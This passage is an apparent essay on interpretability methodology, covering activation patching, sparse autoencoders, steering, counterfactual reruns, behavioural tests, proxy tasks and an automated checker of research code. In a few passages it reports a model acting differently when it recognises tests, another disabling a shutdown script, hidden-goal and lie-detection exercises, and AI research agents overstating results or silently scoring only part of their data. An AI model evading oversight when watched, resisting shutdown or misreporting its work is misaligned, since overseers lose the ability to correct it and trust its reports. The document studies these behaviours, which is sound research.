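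E[p(y ∣ do(h_S := h′_S), x)] ≠ E[p(y ∣ x)]

Authors often go on to call S "the mechanism", which suggests that the model could not have produced the behaviour without it. For one prompt, that claim says that removing S would have changed the answer:

y_{h_S←0}(x₀) ≠ y(x₀)

If a model has a backup component, the patching result can hold even though the necessity claim is false. Suppose attention head A writes a refusal signal, and head B, in a later layer, writes the same signal only when A has not. Researchers might then find the following (invented) refusal rates.

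| Requests | Change to the model | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | None | 90% |
| Harmful | Ablate A | 88% |
| Harmful | Ablate B | 90% |
| Harmful | Ablate A and B | 15% |
| Harmless | None | 2% |
| Harmless | Patch in A's output from a harmful request | 85% |

Patching A's signal into harmless requests makes the model refuse most of them, so the signal is usually sufficient for refusal. A is not necessary, because the model still refuses 88% of harmful requests with A ablated. Researchers who ran only the patching experiment would call A the mechanism, while those who ran only the ablation would conclude that A hardly matters.

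Real networks behave this way. When McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated an attention layer in *The Hydra Effect*, a later attention layer had a larger effect and partly made up for the loss. A related problem arises when several causes are active and each is enough to produce the effect alone. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, points out that researchers will systematically miss such causes if they ask only what changes when one of them is absent.

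Joshi and colleagues endorse Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to patch in both directions, from a run with the behaviour into one without it, and the reverse. In this example, the reverse test would show that A is dispensable, but it would not reveal B. Ablating pairs of heads would reveal B, but the number of tests grows quickly, since 50 heads form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* cites a search by Gong and others that takes less computation. They remove the main components and then measure which of the remaining ones have become more important.

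### Sparse autoencoders and uniqueness

Authors who train a sparse autoencoder sometimes report that it has found the model's concepts. The training minimises this quantity, averaged over many activations a:

‖a − ψ(φ(a))‖² + λ‖φ(a)‖₁

Here φ(a) is the list of features, and ψ rebuilds the activations from it. The first term measures the rebuilding error, and the second penalises heavy use of features, with λ setting the size of the penalty. A low total means that the features describe the activations accurately and compactly. To say that they are the model's concepts is to claim that

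φ(a) = PDc

where c is the true list of concepts, D changes only their scale and P changes only their order. Joshi and colleagues object that several different sets of sparse features can achieve similar totals, so a low total cannot show that any one of them is the true list.

Better data can narrow the choice. Joshi and others earlier designed an autoencoder that trains on pairs of texts differing in some of their concepts. They proved that it recovers those concepts, up to order and scale, if they vary enough from pair to pair. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, the autoencoder recovers a mixture of the two. Even when the proof applies, it covers only which features are present, and researchers still need an intervention to show that the model uses them.

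### Steering and representation

In steering, researchers add a multiple α of some direction v to the activations h. Suppose the refusal rate is 50%, 65% and 85% when α is 0, 2 and 4 (again invented). This shows that p(y ∣ do(h := h + αv)) varies with α, so the researchers can use α to control refusal. If they write that the model "has a refusal variable", they also claim that v matches something in the computation behind its ordinary refusals. But v might mix refusal with a formal tone, or cause refusals through a mechanism that the model does not normally use.

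Joshi and colleagues would want to know whether v works on other kinds of prompt, whether it affects only the intended concept, and ideally whether changes to v combine with the model's other computations as changes to a real causal variable would. Someone who only needs a model that refuses more often can skip these checks and describe v as a way of steering the model.

### Which verb for which evidence

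Much of this advice is about which verb to use. The table applies the codebook to the invented refusal study.

| Wording | Evidence it calls for | In the refusal study |
|---|---|---|
| "is decodable from", "predicts" | Accuracy on new prompts, compared with the base rate | The probe's 92% against 50% |
| "affects", "mediates", "is sufficient for" | A stated edit that changes the output on stated prompts | The rise from 50% to 80% |
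| "encodes", "represents" | Decodable information, plus edits showing that the model uses that information and not something correlated with it | Partial, since h′ may also carry tone or topic |
| "computes", "performs" | Edits to each proposed step, with outputs that match predictions made in advance | None |
| "the circuit", "is necessary for" | Tests that rule out backups and rival circuits | None |

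The verb "encodes" causes the most trouble, and even Joshi and colleagues use it inconsistently. Their codebook classifies it as a counterfactual claim, but their checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association. Elsewhere they write that a probe result supports "encodes" only if an intervention shows that the model uses the information. Since specialists in causal language place the word at three different levels in one paper, other authors should define it or avoid it.

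The checklist's other items are more useful. Authors fill in what they measured, the level of their evidence, the level of their claim, the alternatives they have not ruled out, and the models and tasks to which the result applies. If the claim is at a higher level than the evidence, they either run a stronger experiment or weaken the claim. "We find the refusal circuit in layer 15" might become "Setting 50 neurons in layer 15 to their average over refused requests raised refusal from 50% to 80% on 1,000 harmful requests. We did not look for backup components."

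### Rerunning the same prompt

Joshi and colleagues seem too pessimistic about a computer program when they write that counterfactual claims remain "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". Doctors have to infer what would have happened if a patient had not taken a drug, but a researcher can rerun the same model on the same prompt with one activation changed and read the answer. If the software always picks the most probable token, the process has no randomness, so the rerun shows what the model would have answered with that change.

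Most chatbots pick tokens partly at random, but Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, show how to handle this. Software can sample a token by adding a random number U(w) to the model's score for each candidate w and taking the highest total:

next token = argmax over w of (score(w) + U(w))

Sampling text with random numbers from a Gumbel distribution can reproduce the model's probabilities exactly. Fixing those numbers determines the output, so researchers can edit the model, reuse the same numbers and see what text would have appeared. If nobody saved the numbers, researchers can draw a set consistent with the text the model produced.

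Whether an edit would have changed a particular run depends on how the software samples. Suppose the model's reply is a single choice between refusing and complying, the original run complied, and an edit raises the chance of refusal on that prompt from 10% to 70%. Under the Gumbel rule, every random draw that led to refusal before the edit still does so afterwards, so the chance that the edit would have changed this run is (0.7 − 0.1)/0.9, or about 67%. A more unusual sampling rule could give the same 10% and 70% but turn all the earlier refusals into compliance, which would make the chance 0.7/0.9, or about 78%. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that, in general, two causal models can give the same probabilities for every intervention but different ones for counterfactuals. Researchers who run the model themselves can look up the sampling rule and save the random numbers, which removes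 this uncertainty.

The objection therefore succeeds for claims about raw activations. A researcher can check a claim such as "Setting these 50 neurons to h′ would have made the model refuse this prompt" in seconds. The network's code and sampling rule seem to supply the structural model that a counterfactual needs, although Joshi and colleagues say that patching lacks one. They partly allow for this, since they say it is an open question when patching and true counterfactuals coincide.

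Researchers still have to say what they hold fixed. In the backup example, suppose they ablate A and rerun the model on one harmful request. If B can change in response, the model still refuses, so A was not necessary. If they freeze B at its inactive value from the original run, the model complies, so A was necessary. Both results are correct, because the first test lets B compensate for the loss of A and the second does not.

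### From activations to concepts

A larger limitation of rerunning a prompt is that it shows the effects of changing numbers inside the model, while papers usually make claims about concepts. To test whether the model would have refused "if it had recognised the request as harmful", a researcher must first know which of those numbers represent harm.

Suppose two neurons have the values 3 and 1 on some prompt. One team calls the first neuron "harm" and the second "hostile tone". Another team calls their sum, 4, "harm" and their difference, 2, "hostile tone". Each description can be computed from the other. To remove harm, the first team sets the neurons to 0 and 1. The second team sets the sum to 0 and keeps the difference at 2, so the neurons become 1 and −1. The model's output may differ between the two interventions, but neither result shows which team found harm. To find out, the teams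 would need prompts that have harm or a hostile tone without the other, such as politely worded requests for something dangerous.

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) formally defines a network as implementing an algorithm, under a stated alignment between their parts, if both respond in the same way to matching changes. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the alignment may be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm perfectly. They also found near-perfect matches in untrained models. Allowing only linear alignments avoids this result, but the claim then depends on the assumption that the network stores information linearly, which some recent evidence contradicts. Linearity also would not settle the dispute over harm, since sums and differences are linear too.

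An edit aimed at one concept can also change others. Ravfogel and colleagues used a standard editing method to move the Louvre from Paris to Rome in the model GPT2-XL, then computed the counterfactual versions of 75 sentences about the museum. About 55% of the new sentences placed it in Rome, and the rest still placed it in Paris. Unrelated details also changed. In one sentence, the museum's founder changed from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian, and the founding date from 1308 to 1108. These are proper counterfactuals for that edit, but they do not show what the model would have written if only its information about the museum's location had been different. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) adds that working token by token makes it harder to keep the meaning of such texts consistent.

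### Defining interpretability by symmetries

A rival proposal starts from the person who has to understand the model. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field lacks a testable definition of "interpretable" and offers one based on symmetries. A symmetry is a change to one thing that leaves another the same. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) gives the example of absolute value, which stays the same when z is replaced with −z (|−z| = |z|).

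Barbiero and colleagues set four conditions:

- Inference equivariance: the user can predict the model's output. Translating the input into the user's terms and predicting from there gives the same result as running the model and translating its output.
- Information invariance: the model keeps only the information that the task needs. Without this the user could never check all the predictions, since even a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions.
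- Concept-closure invariance: the model's variables mean what the user's words mean, as "noir" picks out the same objects as "black".
- Structural invariance: the model calculates in a way that the user can reason about.

A model whose output tends to be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 illustrates structural invariance. A student who can only think in weighted sums cannot reproduce the model, but a researcher who can use a wider range of formulas can, so the model is interpretable only to the researcher. Sparse autoencoders fail this condition when an arbitrary network connects the features to the output, because the user then does not know what form the calculation takes.

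Joshi and colleagues regard the symmetry-based account of Barbiero and colleagues as partly complementary to their own view. Symmetries specify the changes of description under which an explanation should still hold, while identifiability specifies which descriptions the evidence cannot distinguish. One of Joshi and colleagues' two complaints is that Barbiero and colleagues do not explain how breaking a symmetry causes an existing method to fail in a concrete way. This is only partly fair, since Barbiero and colleagues name methods that fail three of the four conditions (all but inference equivariance) and observe that concept-based models that ignore structure often behave arbitrarily. But they report no experiment connecting a broken symmetry to a wrong conclusion.

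The other complaint is that researchers who look only for structure that suits human users may miss structure that affects what the model does. For example, someone who expected Llama to carry digits would not have looked for the positions on circles that Feucht and colleagues found in it.

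## Whether more measurements can explain behaviour

Authors who match their claims to their evidence may be left with a list of measurements. In the invented addition study, the list would contain the 92% score, the errors on carries and the effect of layer 12. The researchers could add tests of subtraction, longer numbers and other layers. Some philosophers and machine learning researchers hold that more measurements only give readers more to explain. Others answer that researchers can explain a model's behaviour through careful behavioural experiments, without looking inside the model, or that success on a useful task matters more than explanation.

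### Effects as things to be explained

In a 2000 essay on psychology, the philosopher Robert Cummins argued against stopping at measurements. Psychologists call their reliable findings "effects". In the McGurk effect, people who hear "ba" while watching a mouth say "ga" often report hearing "da". Citing the McGurk effect doesn't explain why a particular listener heard "da", because it only means that listeners often do under these conditions. Cummins thought psychologists also had to explain such effects by working out how the mind produces them.

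"The model fails on carries" is an effect in this sense. A reader who asks why the model got 68 + 27 wrong learns from it only that the model often gets sums with carries wrong.

Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, distinguished describing a phenomenon from describing its mechanism. One of his examples is a set of equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952, which accurately reproduce the electrical pulse that travels along a nerve cell. Hodgkin and Huxley warned that this accuracy was not evidence for the mechanism they had in mind. Biologists only later identified the channels that let ions through the cell's membrane.

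The distinction is less sharp than it looks, though. Physiologists could use the equations to calculate what would happen if the voltage changed, and an account that allows such predictions explains something even if the parts are unknown. The invented study's results allow far fewer predictions of this kind. For example, nobody could use them to predict whether training on more sums with carries would reduce the errors.

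In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr gave a more detailed scheme, with three levels at which someone can understand an information-processing system. He illustrated them with a cash register. The computational level covers what the register does, which is add prices, and why addition is the right operation for a shop. The algorithmic level covers how the register represents numbers and what steps it follows, perhaps working from right to left and carrying. The implementation level covers the wheels or chips that carry out those steps. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) applies the scheme to language models, where the levels become the function that shaped the model, the solution it seems to have found, and the weights and units that implement that solution.

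The 92% score belongs to the computational level, and ten more scores of the same kind might reveal nothing about the algorithm.

### Starting from an idea

Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, makes a similar complaint about papers whose main result is a higher benchmark score. Such papers show where a method works and how well, but mostly not why. If authors change several things at once, and some help while others hurt, the final score can't show which changes helped. Diaz-Rodriguez also cites research in which the choice of test set often decided which method looked best, and differences between random seeds could be larger than the reported gains.

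The proposed alternative starts with an idea about how or why a system behaves, including where the idea applies. Authors then derive a "signature", a pattern that they should see in a real model if the idea is right. They design an experiment to look for that pattern, including at least one condition in which it should weaken or disappear.

In one example from the theory of how classifiers learn, mathematicians proved that when a straight boundary can separate two groups of examples, a standard training method gradually moves towards the boundary with the widest margin between the groups. If real networks behave similarly, their margins should keep growing after they have stopped making errors on the training data. Lyu and Li tested this in image classifiers in 2020 and found that the margins did keep growing. A benchmark score could not have shown this growth, because the training errors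 had already reached zero.

Diaz-Rodriguez also works through a hypothetical study of language models, and this one is less convincing. It tests "topic inertia", the idea, suggested by a simplified theory of attention, that a model should stick more closely to the topic of its prompt as the prompt gets longer. The imagined researchers give three language models prompts of 10 to 200 tokens, taken from 200 private documents, and measure how similar each model's text is to its prompt. Similarity rises with prompt length in the three models, as predicted, but not in an older kind of network without attention.

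Almost any account of language models predicts the same rise. A prompt of 10 tokens often leaves the topic unclear, while one of 200 tokens usually doesn't, so any competent model should stay closer to the topic of the longer one. The older network may fail to show the rise because it produces poor text, whatever the role of attention. The experiment could have refuted topic inertia, but the observed rise gives little reason to prefer topic inertia to the obvious alternative, that longer prompts make the topic clearer. A better test would vary the prompt's length while keeping the topic equally clear.

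Diaz-Rodriguez anticipates another objection, that researchers may unconsciously tune a targeted test until it confirms their preferred explanation, which is harder to do with a public benchmark. Diaz-Rodriguez replies that explicit signatures and negative controls can make a targeted test as rigorous as a benchmark. That seems right if researchers fix the signature before they see the results.

### When one neuron fits two descriptions

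Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, apply similar standards to claims about a model's internals. They want such claims to be falsifiable, meaning that a targeted test could show them to be wrong, and reproducible, meaning that researchers find the same mechanism across runs and on somewhat different inputs. The claims should also predict what will happen in untested conditions.

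The main example is a program that translates English into Spanish. Given "The doctor lost a stethoscope", it writes "El doctor", the masculine form. The English sentence doesn't specify the doctor's sex, but Spanish requires a choice. Researchers find a neuron that controls this choice. In the toy training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, so the neuron might respond to "doctor" or to "male". If it responds to "doctor", the program is assigning a sex based on profession, which may be a bias its developers want to remove. If it responds to "male", the program may only be expressing information in the sentence.

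Testing more sentences like those in the training data would not help, because the neuron would respond to all of them under either description. Lee and colleagues conclude that researchers can decide between the descriptions only by testing cases where their predictions differ. Sentences about a female doctor or a male nurse are such cases.

Lee and colleagues also rate four families of methods against their three standards, and none meets them all. Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility and probes pass, but both get only "maybe" on falsifiability and prediction. Maps of a model's attention fail all three standards, while models built around concepts that experts chose in advance are falsifiable but not predictive. These ratings are rough, because falsifiability depends more on the claim than on the method. For example, "This probe will identify carries in new sums with at least 90%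 accuracy" is much easier to refute than "Layer 12 is involved in carrying", even if the evidence for both comes from the same probe.

### Prompts as experiments

Researchers who study behaviour can accept much of this and still reject the idea that explaining a model's behaviour requires examining its internals. In *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, Holtzman and Tan (2025) distinguish prompt engineering from what they call prompt science. A prompt engineer searches for wording that raises a score and need not care why it works, while a prompt scientist changes the wording to test a falsifiable claim, such as that adding "let's think step by step" improves a model's results on mathematics problems.

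They argue that this kind of work has found most of what researchers know language models can do, including learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. They write that if people met an intelligent alien species, they could learn things by playing card games with it that would be hard to learn by dissection.

An early study of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, reported a range of impressive new abilities. McCoy and others then showed that some of them did not generalise as expected. For example, GPT-4 could decode text written in a shift cipher but had trouble encoding it, although the two tasks need almost the same steps. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so with a shift of three, A becomes D.

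That difference is an effect, and Cummins would ask for an explanation. McCoy and others proposed one based on the model's training, which teaches it to produce likely text. Decoding produces ordinary English, which is likely, while encoding produces a string of letters that the model has rarely or never seen. If this explanation is right, decoding should also become harder when the hidden message is an unlikely sequence of words, and they found that it did. The explanation belongs to Marr's computational level and does not mention layers or neurons, yet it made a new prediction that could have failed.

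The account of the ciphers also predicts trouble with other tasks whenever the correct answer is unlikely text. *Scientific Explanation and Natural Language* (2022) describes two traditions in the philosophy of explanation. In one, a good explanation shows that apparently unrelated facts belong to a common pattern. In the other, it identifies the causes that made a difference to whether the event happened. The account does well by the first standard. It also partly meets the second, because the researchers changed how likely the answer was and saw accuracy change.

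Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to find things they weren't looking for, such as internal signs of whether a model can recall facts about a person or place. Holtzman and Tan therefore overstate their case when they write that interpretability has so far "largely confirmed hypotheses we've already formulated". They also go too far in listing, among the advantages of studying models instead of people, that models "do not suffer from observer effects", since Anthropic found in 2025 that recent models react to being tested.

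When Anthropic ran its existing safety tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognising tests from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. More tests of the same kind would still have given 0%. The 8% may partly reflect side effects of editing the activations, and Google DeepMind calls ruling these out a core difficulty.

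### Behaviour first, internals second

Trott defends both ways of studying language models, comparing behavioural work to cognitive psychology and work on internals to neuroscience. A researcher might use behavioural work to map what a model can and cannot do, then study its internals to find out how it does it. This order is sensible because it helps the researcher avoid trying to explain an ability the model doesn't have.

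One of Trott's own studies shows that a test score can help answer a question about why something happens, even when the mechanism is unknown. Psychologists disagree about whether people are born with the ability to reason about what others know or acquire it partly by hearing language. Trott and colleagues gave a test of this ability to GPT-3, a model from 2020 that had learned only from text. Its answers were sensitive to what the characters in the test knew, but less so than people's answers. The study therefore measured how well a learner could do on that test from language alone. Trott acknowledges that a sceptic could instead take the result as evidence that the test is poor.

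Trott also worries about researchers, both enthusiasts and sceptics, who draw large conclusions from a single screenshot. More screenshots often would not help, because the hypothesis is too vague for anyone to say what would count for or against it.

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that methods that look inside models for beliefs, desires or intentions are too fragile to settle questions about those states. They would base interpretability on severe tests of behaviour in many realistic contexts and use the internal methods as support. A severe test is one that a claim would probably fail if it were false.

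Their view is most persuasive for words like "belief". Suppose researchers find a direction in a model's activations and call it the belief that a shop is closed. To justify the name, they would have to show that changing the direction affects the model's behaviour in the ways a belief would. The model should advise a customer not to go there, suggest another shop, and stop doing both if told that the shop has reopened. If none of this happened, nobody should accept the label, however accurately a probe could read the direction. The argument is weaker for claims such as "this neuron stores the last digit of the sum", which describe a computation without using an everyday word for a state of mind.

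### Judging methods by proxy tasks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, including Neel Nanda, had hoped to reverse-engineer whole networks. By late 2025 they were disappointed with the results and decided to judge their work by proxy tasks. A proxy task is an objective test that researchers can run on today's models and that should show progress towards a goal they cannot yet test. For example, if the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when they are being tested, the proxy task is to stop a current model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from doing so.

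The team's experience with sparse autoencoders explains the change. In 2024 they spent much of their time reducing the reconstruction error, and it fell, but nobody knew what a smaller error meant for anything they cared about. They learned more when they tried to use the features. For example, they had predicted that probes built on sparse features would cope better with unfamiliar kinds of text, but this was mostly false. Sparse autoencoders proved more useful for discovering unexpected things in a model than for studying something already identified.

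The team does not think more measurements are always better. They measured reconstruction error precisely but learned little from it, because they had no account of what should follow from the result.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends that researchers try simple methods first. It describes a study in which a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved mathematics problems in a computer terminal. The model was told that it would be shut down if it asked for the next problem before finishing them all, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. This looked like self-preservation, but after reading the model's written reasoning, the researchers suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came before everything else, the model always complied, and they stopped there without examining its activations.

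Confusion about priorities is a useful explanation because it identifies what to change, but the evidence doesn't fully establish it. A model with a weak tendency to avoid shutdown might also comply once the order became emphatic enough. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could keep the instructions just as ambiguous but replace the shutdown with something harmless, such as switching to a different set of problems. A model that is confused about priorities should ignore the new instruction about as often as it ignored the shutdown order, while a model that is avoiding shutdown should ignore it less often.

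A proxy task can itself test understanding, although critics worry that such tasks will crowd understanding out. In one that Google DeepMind recommends, one team trains a hidden goal into a model and a second team, which doesn't know the goal, tries to find it. Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, tells researchers to commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the metric. A commenter on DeepMind's post raised a different objection, that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. The DeepMind team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but its members disagree about how many.

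### Does success on a proxy carry over?

Joshi and colleagues reply that judging methods by proxy tasks assumes identifiability, which it was meant to avoid. A method may succeed on a proxy for reasons that don't hold elsewhere. Its success supports a broader conclusion only if the proxy constrains the structure that matters, ruling out any account of the model on which the method would pass the proxy but fail at the real goal. They cite the probes built on sparse features, which failed on unfamiliar text because the training data had not determined which features should carry over.

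Google DeepMind's example of a bad proxy supports the view that more measurements don't always explain behaviour. In this example, one lie detector looks for admissions such as "I should lie now" in a model's reasoning, while another responds to deception itself. If every lie in the test set comes with an admission, both detectors can score 98%. A thousand more examples of that kind will not distinguish them, and the first detector will miss any lie that a model tells without admitting it.

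As a general rule, however, the reply is too strict. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane discovered in 1971 how it relieves pain. They had good reason to expect it to work on the next patient because it had worked on so many different ones. Tests on varied cases can justify a prediction about similar cases even if nobody knows the mechanism.

Both sides can also cite the failed probes as evidence. Google DeepMind discovered the failure by running a proxy task, and counts that discovery as a success for the approach. Joshi and colleagues say that analysing identifiability makes such failures predictable, but they list as an open question whether criteria of this sort can predict which prompts an edit will carry over to before anyone makes the edit. They also accept that sorting inputs into two classes requires less than editing a single fact. Sorting requires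 only a description of the activations in which a straight boundary can separate the classes, while editing requires researchers to isolate the fact.

Their reply is strongest for future models, which is where Google DeepMind most wants its results to apply. Researchers cannot test models that don't exist yet, so they cannot rely on varied cases as doctors did with aspirin. They need some reason to think that whatever made a method work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 will still be there in its successors, and that is a claim about structure. The team tells researchers to keep asking how a proxy could diverge from the goal but, as *Balancing Rigor and Utility* points out, the post does not explain how they would notice if it did.

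### Explanations that name no circuit

Researchers also explain models in ways other than measuring behaviour or finding parts inside the model. *Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, classifies explanations by level of organisation, mode of analysis, temporal scope and scope of generalisation. The classification covers analyses of training and statistical theories of learning as well as mechanistic interpretability. An account of a circuit in one model and a theory of how networks learn to add could both be correct, because they describe different levels and different stretches of time.

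The paper applies its scheme to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, and to grokking. In grokking, a network first learns its training examples perfectly but fails on new ones. Much later, it starts to get new examples right too, without any further drop in training errors that would explain the improvement.

In 2023 Nanda and others explained one case of grokking by reverse-engineering a small network that had learned addition on a circle of numbers, like the hours on a clock. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) explains grokking through training instead. Once a network makes no errors on its training data, many different settings of its weights would do equally well. The paper shows that training then approximately solves this problem:

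minimise ‖θ‖² subject to L(θ) = 0

Here θ is the list of weights, ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares, and L is the error on the training data. In effect, training drifts towards the smallest weights that still fit the data.

A model with two weights shows why favouring small weights could help with new examples. Suppose the right answer is always x₁ + x₂, the model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the only training example has both inputs equal to 1, with the answer 2. Any weights that add up to 2 fit this example perfectly. If training first reaches w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0, the sum of the squared weights is 4, and the model outputs 0 instead of 1 when the inputs are 0 and 1. With both weights equal to 1, the sum of squares is 2, and the model's output is correct for all inputs. A training method that favours small weights will move the model from the first setting to the second while the training error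 stays at practically zero.

This account identifies no circuit, but it predicts that removing all pressure towards small weights would leave the two-weight model at its first setting, still getting new examples wrong. So far, the paper's results do not cover cross-entropy, the measure of error that developers normally use to train language models, and its analysis of separate components covers only two-layer networks.

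A statistical explanation of the invented addition results could be even simpler. Perhaps the training text contains few sums with carries, and the model is less accurate on whatever it has seen less often. That would explain the pattern of errors, and it implies that adding such sums to the training data would remove most of the errors. This explanation does not identify the steps the model follows, but a developer who only wants better arithmetic might not need to know them.

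*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) proposes that theories of training and research on circuits should support each other. A theory of training could explain how mechanisms form and when the assumptions behind circuit research hold, and circuit researchers would supply findings for the theory to explain.

### Ten more scores or one experiment

The invented paper's results still don't show whether its model carries unreliably or has memorised sums, few of which involve carrying. Suppose the researchers run ten more benchmarks, covering subtraction, word problems, sums in French and so on, and the scores range from 58% to 95%. They would learn much more about where the model is useful, but nothing more about how it adds unless the two explanations predict different scores.

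The first test could not distinguish between the explanations because carries and rarity were correlated, as "doctor" and "male" were in the translation example. About 45% of two-digit sums need a carry from the ones column, so roughly 225 of the original 500 did. If all 40 errors were on those sums, the model got about 18% of them wrong. A better experiment would use a model with public training data and choose 200 sums for each of four groups.

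| Sums | Errors if the model carries unreliably | Errors if the model has memorised sums | Invented result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry, common in training | About 36 | Few | 33 |
| Carry, rare in training | About 36 | Many | 38 |
| No carry, common in training | Few | Few | 2 |
| No carry, rare in training | Few | Many | 4 |

The two accounts lead to different predictions for common sums with carries and rare sums without them. In both groups, the hypothetical result fits the account in which carrying is unreliable.

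The wrong answers themselves contain more evidence. A model that drops a carry should answer 32 to 17 + 25, exactly ten too low. A model that has not memorised the sum might give 32, but it might also give 41, 43 or 52. The strength of such evidence is the ratio

p(result ∣ carrying) / p(result ∣ memorising)

Suppose we would expect 90% of a model's wrong answers to be exactly ten too low if it carries unreliably, but 20% if it has memorised sums. Each answer that is exactly ten too low then favours unreliable carrying by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5 to 1. Five of them favour it by about 1,800 to 1 if the errors are independent. If each of the ten benchmark scores is equally likely under both accounts, every ratio is 1, so all ten scores together favour neither account.

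The experiment can only compare the accounts that someone has thought of. A third account is that the model combines a rough estimate of the sum with an exact last digit, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to do, but does it badly. Such a model could also miss by ten, but when the sum is 42 it should sometimes answer 52 as well as 32. If almost all the errors are too low, that counts against this account as well, unless the model's estimates are consistently low.

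Benchmark scores can be as informative as a purpose-built experiment if competing explanations predict different scores. There are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, so a model that relied on memory would get almost none of those sums right. A model that added column by column and dropped 18% of its carries would get 3,847 + 2,689 right about 55% of the time (0.82³), because that sum needs three carries. One score on sums like that would be better evidence about the mechanism than the other nine scores combined.

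A measurement helps explain a behaviour when at least two stated accounts of that behaviour predict different results, and the account that fits the result also predicts what would happen if something changed. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) sets a similar standard for researchers who use language models to explain people's choices. Accurate predictions are not enough, because a system could predict a choice first and then write a plausible reason for it. Researchers should name the weaker alternatives that their study leaves open and show that the evidence distinguishes them. They should also state exactly what they are explaining, since evidence about what someone paid attention to may be useless for a claim about how much they dislike losses.

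The same number can thus be only a description in one paper and evidence for an explanation in another. Researchers could sort the invented study's 40 wrong answers again, by how far each was from the correct one, without rerunning the model.

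## The case for checking code and data, and the record of reporting checklists

In the sample disclosure for the addition study, the authors wrote that they had disabled part of layer 12. Suppose a bug in their code had disabled part of layer 13 instead. The disclosure would be just as modest and specific, but its one causal claim would be false. A reviewer who read only the paper could not have found the bug, but someone who ran the code might have found it in an afternoon.

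Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Story is Not the Science* that reviewers mostly judge how a paper tells its story. Even when authors share their code, reviewers seldom have time to run it, and their workload is growing. Submissions to NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, rose from 1,420 in 2013 to 21,575 in 2025. The group wrote a program, MechEvalAgent, to run and check the code behind mechanistic interpretability research. It runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's tool that lets a language model write and run software.

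### How MechEvalAgent checks a project

1. **Materials.** The researchers assemble the project's plan, its code and data, a walkthrough of the code, and the final report. Published papers rarely come with a plan, so for these they take the goals and methods from the paper.
2. **Coherence.** The program compares the plan with the code, and the recorded results with the conclusions. It also checks whether the effects are large enough to matter, whether the authors justify their choices, and whether they report error bars or something equivalent.
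3. **Execution.** It runs each block of code and checks that the block works and computes what its description promises.
4. **Replication.** A fresh session of the same language model repeats the experiment without seeing the report, so that it cannot copy the answers. A separate agent then compares the two sets of results, allowing a difference of up to 5%.
5. **Generalisation.** The program gets three attempts to find a new model or new data on which the finding also holds. One success is enough.

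Every check ends in a pass or a fail. Bai and colleagues ran the whole process three times and counted a check as passed only if it passed in all three runs.

They tried it on 30 projects. An AI agent had produced 20 of them, ten by repeating well-known studies and ten by investigating open questions such as how a model recognises sarcasm. Human researchers had written the other ten. The overall results therefore mostly reflect research by AI agents.

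### What the program found

Three of the authors assessed the same projects with the same checklist, one person to each project. MechEvalAgent agreed with them on 86.4% of checks for the repeated studies and 80.5% for each of the other groups. The projects passed roughly three quarters of the checks, and two assessors who each passed three quarters of the items at random would agree 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). Agreement above 80% is clearly better than that, but less impressive than it would be if chance agreement were low. When Bai and colleagues withheld the code, or let MechEvalAgent read the code but not run it, agreement dropped to about 45% on average.

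The human assessors found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and another 51 that they had missed. (An appendix gives averages for the issues that only the program found, and over 30 projects they add up to about 137. That is almost exactly the number that either side found, 67 + 20 + 51, so the appendix has probably mislabelled the total.)

Some of the failures could not be seen from the reports. In one project, an AI agent studied how a model completes acronyms and reported a correlation of 0.66 for its circuit. The agent's code had scored only the first 20 examples, and its report did not mention this. The replication gave 0.72, which was better for the agent's claim. In a human-written project on removing concepts from models, the program found no code for two of the paper's experiments, so nobody could rerun them from the published files.

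Careful reading alone could catch other failures. One AI agent wrote that its results "strongly supported" a circuit that retained −4.2% of the model's performance. Another called a circuit important although disabling it did only 0.73 times as much damage as disabling random parts of the model.

More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, but one broken block of code was enough for a failure. AI agents often write a block, hit an error and fix it in the next block, so a failed check does not necessarily mean that a project's findings were wrong.

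### Where the program went wrong

The human assessors found 20 failures that MechEvalAgent missed. In one, an AI agent reported that a neuron contributed +0.13 across a set of multilingual tasks, but the figure came from the translation task alone.

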